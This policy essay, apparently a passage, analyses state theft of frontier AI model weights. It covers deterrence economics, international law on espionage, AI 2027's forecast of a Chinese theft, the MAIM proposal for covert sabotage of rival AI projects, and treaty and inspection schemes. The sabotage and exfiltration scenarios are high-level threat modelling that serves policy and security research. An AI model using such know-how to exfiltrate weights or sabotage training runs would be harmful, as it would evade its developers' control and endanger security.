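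The risk of escalation could deter theft more than a larger ordinary penalty would. If a theft had a 1 percent chance of starting a crisis that cost the thief $100 billion, its expected cost would rise by $1 billion, ten times the increase from doubling the ordinary penalty. The risk is hard to estimate, but it depends on how tense relations already are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

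### How law could change the terms

**Penalties.** Suppose the United States can impose $200 million in costs by itself, and its allies would add another $200 million if they agreed that the theft broke international law. That agreement would double S, as in the table. But allies can already impose many penalties without deciding that the theft was illegal, so a clear rule would add only the victim's countermeasures and any penalties its allies would otherwise have held back.

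Uncertainty about the law doesn't necessarily lower the penalty a state expects for stealing. If a state sees a 50% chance of a $400 million penalty and a 50% chance of none, its expected penalty is $200 million, the same as if a $200 million penalty were certain. The uncertain penalty may deter a cautious government more. Legal uncertainty makes theft more attractive if it gives the victim's allies an excuse to do nothing.

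A government may be more willing to accuse another state of stealing model weights if it can cite a rule against the theft. But if it plans countermeasures, it needs to be surer of its evidence, because countermeasures against the wrong state are unlawful. A clear rule could therefore also delay an accusation.

AI is probably making states less likely to be blamed for cyberattacks. Lee describes a report in which TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, said that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for some of the work. The companies behind the Chinese models don't report criminal misuse of them, so investigators lack a source of evidence that they have when hackers use Claude.

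Domestic law can do much more than international law to lower p and raise C. It can let intelligence agencies share classified warnings with AI companies, help them vet staff and supply them with better equipment. Some companies are already hiring people with intelligence expertise. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. A former spy can teach a company how foreign services work but can't share the government's current secrets.

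Attacks are getting cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite British tests in which an AI model's full attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about £65. By March 2026, the best public models completed more than half of that attack. In a separate test that July, the strongest closed models completed an attack on another simulated network in six or seven out of ten attempts. But the real campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski describe relied on familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and missing updates. The savings would be smaller against a company that had fixed those weaknesses.

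The law can affect a state's decision to steal by making it harder to recruit helpers. An engineer who risks ten years in prison will want more money, or a better reason, than one who thinks he is only breaking a company rule. Domestic criminal law already creates that risk, so a new international rule would add little. The international rule might matter more to a cloud company or university in a third country, which could refuse to help with something its own government had called unlawful. Chinese companies have less freedom to refuse, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work.

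### Do intelligence services care about international law?

One view is that an unwritten rule of sovereignty won't deter spies, who already break foreign laws as part of their work. Some national laws support this view. Britain's Intelligence Services Act of 1994 lets a minister authorize acts abroad that would otherwise be crimes under British law. Russia's 1996 law on foreign intelligence lists the country's economic development and scientific progress among the purposes of spying, so stealing technology is part of the service's job.

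The American statute on covert action forbids the president to authorize anything that violates the Constitution or a federal statute, but it doesn't mention international law. In 2013, Caroline Krass, the nominee for CIA general counsel, told the Senate that the United States complied with international law in covert action "to the extent possible." Spying to collect information falls under different rules, but her answer suggests that government lawyers leave room for actions that violate international law.

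The opposing view is that intelligence services do what their lawyers and courts authorize, so a clearer rule would change what they do. The best evidence comes from Canada. In 2008 the Federal Court refused the country's intelligence service a warrant to collect information abroad, on sovereignty grounds, so the service instead obtained a warrant in 2009 to intercept communications from inside Canada. It also asked allied agencies to help, and in 2013 a judge found that it had kept those requests from the court.

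International law limited what Canada's spy agency could do abroad, but only because a domestic statute required the agency to ask a judge for approval. After the government decided that this limit was too restrictive, Parliament removed it in 2015 by allowing judges to approve operations abroad "without regard to any other law, including that of any foreign state."

Germany is a more lasting example, though it mostly involves domestic law. In 2016 it banned its foreign intelligence service from intercepting, for competitive advantage, communications between foreigners abroad. The ban came a year after the G20 promise, but also after the scandal over Edward Snowden's disclosures, so the promise may have had little influence. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court held that the service must respect the basic rights of foreigners abroad, and the government had to rewrite the law again.

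Legal doubt can also make officials more cautious. During the 1999 war over Kosovo, American commanders held back many of their hacking tools, partly because it was unclear what the law allowed. Pentagon lawyers had warned that misusing them could amount to a war crime. But those tools were meant for attacks, and an officer takes less legal risk by copying a file.

Legal clarity therefore seems to matter most in countries where a judge or an independent lawyer can block an operation. China and Russia, the states most likely to steal American weights, show little sign of such a check. Clarity might matter more for an American ally. The American licensing order of June 2026, which cut off allies' access to Anthropic's best models, gave them a reason to want their own copies. A French or German intelligence service would need its own lawyers to approve a theft, and a clear rule against it would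 make that approval harder to get.

### Forecasts of a theft

*AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, contains the most detailed public forecast of a weight theft. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) describes China stealing the weights of the best American model in early 2027.

Dean reasons mainly from security. He assumed that at the end of 2024 about a thousand employees of a leading American company could work with its weights, which kept it at SL2. He expected the company to reach SL3 during 2026, mostly by restricting fast connections out of its data centers. It would tighten security because its lead of about six months over China would become more valuable as its models sped up AI research. But SL3 doesn't stop a state, and China would want the model for the same reason. Dean expected the American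 government to discover the theft within a month and help the company reach SL5 by the end of 2027.

International law plays no part in this reasoning. The United States responds to the theft with better defenses and with cyberattacks on China's AI projects, which slow China's progress by 40 percent by December 2027. S would be far larger for a government that expected a response like that than for one that expected diplomatic expulsions.

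Dean based some of his estimates on polls of people at AI security workshops:

- In November 2024, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030.
- Seventeen of the 27 thought no company would reach SL5 unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government helped.
- In January 2025, a group of ten put the chance that the American government would discover a theft within a month at about 47 percent.
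- The same group put the chance of at least one foreign spy or coerced person among 200 top researchers in an American government project at 51 percent, against about 32 percent for a Chinese project.

These groups were small, and people who attend a workshop on AI security are presumably more worried about it than most. The 47 percent figure is close to the q of 0.5 in the example above, but a government that discovers a theft may not publicly blame anyone.

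Dean's security forecast has held up well so far. He expected the leading American company to be at SL3 in December 2026, and the reviews reported that month put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level. According to Faisal, Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But in a risk report that August, Anthropic said that no frontier developer could yet meet the standard needed against the most capable state attackers.

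It is too early to grade the prediction of the theft. AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the forecasters' review of their own work, found that progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as predicted on quantitative measures. If the theft were delayed in proportion, it would come in early 2028. It may come sooner, because AI progress sped up afterward. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that by April two of the scenario's authors had moved their forecasts for superhuman programming earlier by about a year and a half.

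FutureSearch, whose forecasters had worked on the original timelines, also called China's expected role "noticeably absent" and lowered its estimate of how much China would matter. That inference is reasonable for anything China would do openly, such as releasing a leading model, but much weaker for theft, which China would try to hide. FutureSearch acknowledges that China's activities may be unknown.

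### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A government that fears a rival's model could also try to stop the rival from finishing it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence based on this threat, in which any state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The saboteurs would begin covertly, for example by corrupting a training run, and could escalate to open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, to bombing data centers. If every government expected this, none would start such a project.

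The proposal depends on governments being frightened enough to carry out the threat. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defense of the proposal published by AI Frontiers, argues that they would be, because a state with sole control of superintelligent AI could dominate all the others. Russia, for example, wouldn't rely on an American promise to use such a system peacefully.

Critics doubt that governments could tell when to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that the scheme needs a level of AI progress that rivals can detect in time to interrupt it. That is harder than watching for missiles, since a data center may look much the same whether it is training a dangerous model or an ordinary one. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* adds that the rules of engagement are far less clear than in the Cold War. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*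 (2025) notes that nobody knows what each state would treat as a red line, or whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets in a war.

Securing the weights could also make deterrence less stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default, but are stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. The defenses that keep spies away from the weights would remove both abilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack, deterrence would depend on threats to launch missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

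The law is much clearer on sabotage than on theft. Disabling a company's servers breaches sovereignty even if the effects threshold applies, and bombing a data center is a use of force. The UN Charter also prohibits threats of force. Rivals could hardly claim self-defense, because a country that trains a powerful model hasn't attacked anyone. But clearer law hasn't always prevented sabotage. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2010. The first *Tallinn Manual* classified it as a use of force.

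A state that steals model weights gets a working model and wants the company to keep making better ones that it can steal later, whereas sabotage gains it only a delay. Secrecy helps a state steal, but the threat of sabotage deters a rival only if the rival knows that sabotage is possible.

In practice, theft and sabotage are hard to tell apart. An intruder who can copy the weights may also be able to damage them, and a company that finds an intruder in its network can't be sure which he came to do. Hendrycks and colleagues treat espionage as the step before covert sabotage, so a government that discovered a theft might respond as if an attack were about to follow.

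A state that can steal its rival's best model has less reason to fear the rival, and so less reason to sabotage it. Better protection for weights could therefore reduce theft but make sabotage more tempting, at least for a government that believes it must not fall behind.

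## Could a treaty or a norm change states' incentives?

Governments could also try to agree not to steal one another's model weights. The proposals range from a statement by one government to a far more demanding arrangement that would send inspectors into data centers and reward compliance with access to chips. Governments are least likely to accept the proposals that would most change a state's incentives to steal.

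### Declaring the theft unlawful

A government can announce, without other states' consent, that copying a frontier model's weights breaches sovereignty. Kurosaki suggests that the United States could clarify its view in an updated national position or a joint statement with its allies. In June 2026, agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI would transform hacking within "months, not years," but Kurosaki points out that they didn't mention what international law allows a state to do when another state targets its AI.

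Such a statement would mainly help the victim, which could take countermeasures and ask its allies to call the theft illegal. If most of the countries that own leading models made the same statement, they would also help create a customary rule. But the statement wouldn't bind a state that rejected it, help anyone detect a theft or reward a state for not stealing.

In return, the government would have to follow its own rule. The CIA, for example, could no longer claim that copying a Chinese company's model was lawful. The government could keep more freedom to spy by confining the statement to weights, since its spies can learn a good deal about a foreign model from the developer's email. But it would then have to explain why sovereignty protects one kind of file and not another. The best answer is probably that the theft of a frontier model does far more harm than the theft of an email.

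### Extending the G20 promise

The commentary in The Strategist proposed that governments make clear that the G20's 2015 promise applies to AI. All G20 members, including the United States, China and Russia, would have to accept the wording. They could take it up when their leaders meet in Miami in mid-December 2026.

Adding the word "AI" to the promise would change little, because secret weights already count as trade secrets. The promise is weak because it covers only theft with commercial intent, so a thief can claim a security purpose. The leaders could remove that excuse by dropping the condition for weights, so that any copying would break the promise. Their intelligence services would presumably object.

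A more modest change would restrict what a government does with stolen weights. Members would promise never to pass them to a company, whatever the reason for taking them. Outsiders would be more likely to detect a breach than the theft itself, because they could compare a product on sale with the original model. The rule would protect the owner's market, but an intelligence service could still run the model for its own analysts.

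Either change would give each member only the same restraint from the others. That may not be enough, because the original promise seems to have achieved little without the threat of sanctions.

### A pledge between the United States and China

A pledge between the two leading AI powers would be easier to negotiate than a G20 text, and Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings in 2026:

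- **Beijing, May.** The two governments planned a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. China's foreign ministry confirmed that they would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- **Washington, September.** They agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify.
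- **Shenzhen, November.** Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the dialogue would also share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

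None of these commitments, as reported, concerns model theft. Bessent said a spying allegation connected with the American chipmaker Nvidia did not come up in the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen.

The two governments also described the September agreement differently. The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still called it artificial intelligence. The difference hardly matters for a dialogue, but a pledge about theft would depend on its exact wording, as the 2015 promise did.

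Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the dialogue could define red lines on several subjects, including model theft. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) consider this too ambitious until the two governments trust each other more. They want experts to exchange technical methods without the governments trading concessions. They take as their example a 2024 statement by Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government wanted to keep humans in control anyway, so neither had to rely on the other's word. The Shenzhen statement on military AI seems similar.

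A pledge not to steal weights would be harder to keep, because at least one government would be giving up something it wanted to do. Neither could easily check whether the other had complied. Some American politicians are wary even of the talks. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that a channel with China would probably involve intellectual property theft. The two sides could exchange ways of testing models without handing over weights, though spies could use regular meetings to recruit the experts who attend.

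After a theft, the victim's government could use the incident channel to ask whether the intruder had come to copy the weights or to damage them. The reply might be a lie, but the other government would have a chance to withdraw its hackers before the victim retaliated.

### Talks at the United Nations

The UN's Global Mechanism, a permanent forum on the security of information technology, began work in 2026. It is open to every UN member and decides by consensus, so any member can block a new norm. It builds on eleven voluntary norms that governments agreed on in 2015. Under one of these, states should not damage critical infrastructure or impair its operation. Calling AI data centers critical infrastructure would therefore help against sabotage, but not against the theft of weights, which can be copied without disrupting the computers.

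The members would need a new norm against copying weights. It would probably be voluntary too, and the forum has no inspectors or judges to decide whether a state had broken it. A state that followed the norm would gain little beyond some credibility when it complained about other states.

The forum's predecessor reached a consensus that AI systems and their training data should be secure. The European Union and several developing countries wanted to give AI threats priority. According to *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder*, the United States and Israel opposed discussing these threats in depth, arguing that they fell outside the mandates of both the old forum and the new one. The United States, which has the most valuable weights to lose, has also opposed a separate group on international law there. Either discussion could lead to a rule against stealing weights.

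In 2025 the UN also announced a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. Neither can enforce anything. They could help governments agree on how dangerous a stolen model would be, but they are unlikely to settle whether spies are allowed to steal one.

### Does the Cybercrime Convention cover spies?

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and it takes effect after 40 states ratify it. China, Russia and the United Kingdom were among the states that signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign at that ceremony.

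The convention requires each member to make it a crime to enter a computer system "without right." Members must also help one another collect evidence and, in many cases, extradite suspects. The convention would be useful against freelance hackers who stole weights and sold them, since a victim could ask for help from any member where the hackers, their servers or their money might be.

The convention requires states to punish certain acts committed "without right", but it doesn't forbid them to spy. An intelligence officer whose own government authorized the break-in can claim that its law gave him the right. The Council of Europe's older cybercrime convention also uses the phrase "without right", and its explanatory report states that the convention leaves conduct under lawful government authority unaffected. The victim's country can still charge the officer under its own law, as the United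 States does without this convention.

A government that wanted to protect a contractor could argue that he had official permission, but it would then be admitting that the break-in was its own act. It could avoid this by refusing to cooperate on security grounds, which the convention allows. If it refused to extradite him only because he was its citizen, it would have to refer the case to its own prosecutors, who might find too little evidence. The convention therefore makes it harder for a state to buy weights from criminals, but does little to stop the state from stealing them itself.

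### Secure weights as part of an inspection system

Governments may someday want an agreement that limits how powerful AI models become or how companies use them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) studies how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance. Inspectors might have to find out where a country keeps its AI chips, whether it is secretly training a large model, and whether the model it submits for testing is the one it uses.

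Inspectors can monitor a model only if they know where all its copies are, so Scher and Thiergart propose keeping the weights from leaving a data center and watching that data center closely. A thief could run a stolen copy with no inspector present, which would defeat the monitoring. Scher and Thiergart list protecting weights among the measures that take years to develop and therefore have to start early.

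The same inspections could help catch a state that steals weights. Copying the file may leave no trace, but the thief has to run the model on chips somewhere. Scher and Thiergart describe an accounting system in which a data center registers what its chips do, inspectors verify part of the record, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. A state would find it hard to hide the computing needed to offer a stolen model to millions of people. Serving a few hundred intelligence analysts would take far fewer chips, and a small data center might escape inspection.

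Some of the equipment would also serve both purposes. Scher and Thiergart favor slowing the connections between groups of chips and the outside world. For instance, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but have an outside connection just fast enough for a model's written answers. This would keep the chips from joining a large training run spread across many sites. It would also slow a thief trying to send out the weights, as would the hardware caps in the draft SL5 standard, which Thiergart later worked on.

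But verification could create new opportunities for theft. One way to check a company's records is to repeat part of its work in a data center that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order." Another is to test a model inside protected chips that show each side only what the two have agreed to reveal, but those chips may not yet be secure enough against a well-funded state. Governments are unlikely to let a rival's inspectors near their best models until they believe the inspectors can't steal them.

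Both governments would have to accept inspections of some of their most sensitive buildings. In return, each would learn whether the other was developing something it feared. Scher and Thiergart assume that both already want this badly, but acknowledge that the United States might not need an agreement if it could preserve its lead with export controls on chips and very strong protection for weights.

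### A non-proliferation treaty for AI

The best-known model for a more ambitious agreement is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they got help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate toward disarmament.

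*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes similar institutions for AI. Each country would regulate its own developers, with security standards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. An international agency would check the national rules, and only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. This would give states a stronger incentive to comply than the voluntary norms do.

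Belfield thinks this could work because very few companies can make the chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export-control arrangement, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. They also depend on frontier training continuing to require enormous computing power, and the case for them would weaken if methods improved or training were spread over many small sites.

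Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. The treaty doesn't mention theft, but that phrase would cover a stolen bomb, and a stolen design once somebody started building from it. Weights are a finished product, so an AI treaty could use similar words to forbid a state to acquire another's unpublished weights without permission, whether by theft, purchase or gift.

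Theft of weights would be harder to detect than theft of nuclear material. IAEA inspectors measure how much uranium and plutonium a country has, and a shortfall suggests that somebody has taken some. Thieves can copy weights and leave the originals in place, so inspectors would have to rely on records of who gained access to the weights, or look for chips running an undeclared model.

A treaty also does not bind states that refuse to join it. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from his workplace in the Netherlands, and Pakistan used them in its nuclear program. Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI treaty without China would leave out the country that American companies worry about most.

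### Paying a rival not to steal

A ban on stealing weights would benefit the leading state more than its rival, which has less to lose and more to gain from theft. Suppose the theft of an American model would be worth $5 billion to China and cost the United States $8 billion, while the theft of a Chinese model would be worth $500 million to the United States and cost China $1 billion. A ban that prevented both thefts would leave the United States $7.5 billion better off and China $4 billion worse off.

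The United States could make up the difference with lower tariffs or better access to chips. If the offer cost the United States $6 billion and was worth the same to China, both countries would be better off than without the pact. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a trade could succeed where a bare promise might fail.

However, China would do even better if it accepted the offer and stole the model anyway. If a discovered theft cost it only the $6 billion reward, stealing would pay unless the chance of discovery was above about 83 percent. Even with a reward of $7.5 billion, the most the United States would pay, the chance would have to be above about 67 percent to deter theft. In the workshop poll that Dean used, the estimated chance of discovery within a month was only about 47 percent. Adding $4 billion of sanctions to the loss of the $6 billion reward would lower the threshold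 to 50 percent.

Chips are a particularly awkward reward because they would also let China run more copies of any models it stole. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose trading chips for Chinese restraint and want to keep export controls out of the talks. The American government is moving away from such a trade, and tightened its chip restrictions a few days before the Shenzhen meeting.

China may also want American chips less than before. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reports that export controls were absent from the May summit, partly because Beijing felt less urgency about getting them eased. In November, Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under license while it tried to develop its own, though he thought it was "probably many years behind." Some Chinese companies still depend on advanced chips rented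 abroad, so access to those might be a more attractive offer.

The imbalance could also shrink as Chinese models improve. Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of the country's AI. A government that starts keeping its models secret has more to lose from theft. But many Chinese companies still publish their weights, so they would gain nothing from a ban on stealing unpublished ones.

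### Would the strongest spying powers bind themselves?

The United States and China both have large intelligence services and want to know what the other's AI can do, so neither is likely to accept a general ban on spying. A ban on copying the weights of unpublished frontier models would restrict them much less, because they could still intercept messages, recruit officials and steal plans. Embassies are a rough precedent, since governments that spy on each other almost everywhere have still agreed that diplomatic archives are off limits. They have sometimes broken that rule, so they would probably not comply perfectly with a narrow ban on copying weights either.

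The governments would have to define the protected models. A threshold based on computing power would be fairly clear but would go out of date as methods improved. The governments could exchange lists of protected models instead, but a company might not want its government to tell a rival which of its secret projects was most important.

Governments also share an interest in keeping dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, which was the purpose of the protocol that the United States and China discussed in May. A state benefits from securing its own weights even if it doesn't trust its rival. The UN Security Council set a precedent for this in 2004, when it required every state to secure materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to keep such weapons from non-state groups.

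An equivalent AI rule could require governments to enforce minimum security standards at their own companies, punish anyone who trades in stolen weights, and report leaks that endanger other countries. Inspectors could check companies' security without having to detect espionage. But defenses that stop a criminal gang may not stop an intelligence service, and a government could sincerely support the rule while stealing from its rivals.

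A government that worries about criminals getting model weights has a reason not to steal them. Theft puts a second copy in another country, perhaps under weaker security, where the original owner can't protect it. A. Q. Khan's network, for example, sold stolen centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Governments that can't agree to stop stealing weights might still agree to guard any copies they have and never pass them on.

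### Spying to check that others comply

An agreement on AI would be less credible if governments couldn't look for violations themselves. Inspectors mainly see what a country declares. In 2009, the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building an undeclared uranium enrichment plant near Qom, which their intelligence services had been watching. A ban on all spying against AI projects could leave governments with no way to find a secret data center, and they might then assume that other countries were violating the agreement.

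The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in 1972, when they limited missile defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and some offensive missiles in a separate interim agreement. Each would check the other's compliance by "national technical means of verification," which mostly meant satellites and other remote sensors. Both agreements contained the same three rules:

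- Each side would use these means consistently with generally recognized principles of international law.
- Neither would interfere with the other's means when the other used them in this way.
- Neither would deliberately conceal things to impede verification, though they didn't have to change their current construction practices.

The clauses protected a kind of spying without naming it. The United States didn't publicly acknowledge its photographic spy satellites until 1978, six years after it agreed to protect the Soviet ones. Governments may therefore be able to regulate AI espionage without first admitting to it.

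In 1983, US satellites also detected a real violation, a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for years before admitting it in 1989, but the United States knew about the radar without having to steal its design.

An AI agreement could try to draw the same distinction between watching a project and taking what it produces:

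| Method | What a rival could learn | Would it get a working model? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of data centers | Their size, cooling and construction | No |
| Records of chips and electricity | Roughly how much computing a project can do | No |
| Informants | Plans, test results and secret projects | No, but perhaps some methods |
| Stolen test reports | What an unreleased model can do | No |
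| Stolen training code | How the company built the model | No, but it could build a better one |
| Stolen weights | Whatever it chooses to test the model for | Yes |

The agreement could protect satellite observation and forbid copying weights. It would neither protect nor ban the use of informants and stolen reports. Choosing a rule for training code is harder, because the code shows both whether a company is breaking a limit on training and how to train a model. Scher and Thiergart recommend interviews and whistleblower programs, which could give inspectors some of the same information without letting a rival read the code.

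Satellites would reveal less about AI than they did about missiles, because they can't show what a data center's computers are doing. Governments would therefore want to look inside those computers, but an intruder who can read test reports may also be able to reach the weights, and the owner can't tell in advance which the intruder will take. The 1972 clauses that protected arms control monitoring wouldn't clearly protect such intrusions, since they covered only methods consistent with international law, and governments disagree about whether hacking qualifies.

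Official inspectors can also be suspected of spying. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A country that admitted foreign experts to its AI data centers would want to search anything they took with them when they left.

The rule against concealment also conflicts with good security. A company at SL5 hides nearly everything about its work, including from people checking whether it is keeping an agreement. Negotiators could borrow the 1972 exception for existing construction practices and agree that ordinary measures to protect weights don't count as concealment. They would then need other ways to see what the company was doing, such as chip inspections or jointly supervised tests.

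The distinction between observing and copying is easier to enforce because the weights are so large. A company that capped the speed of its outside connections, as the draft SL5 standard requires, would make the model much harder to steal over the network, even if it never caught the people reading its reports.
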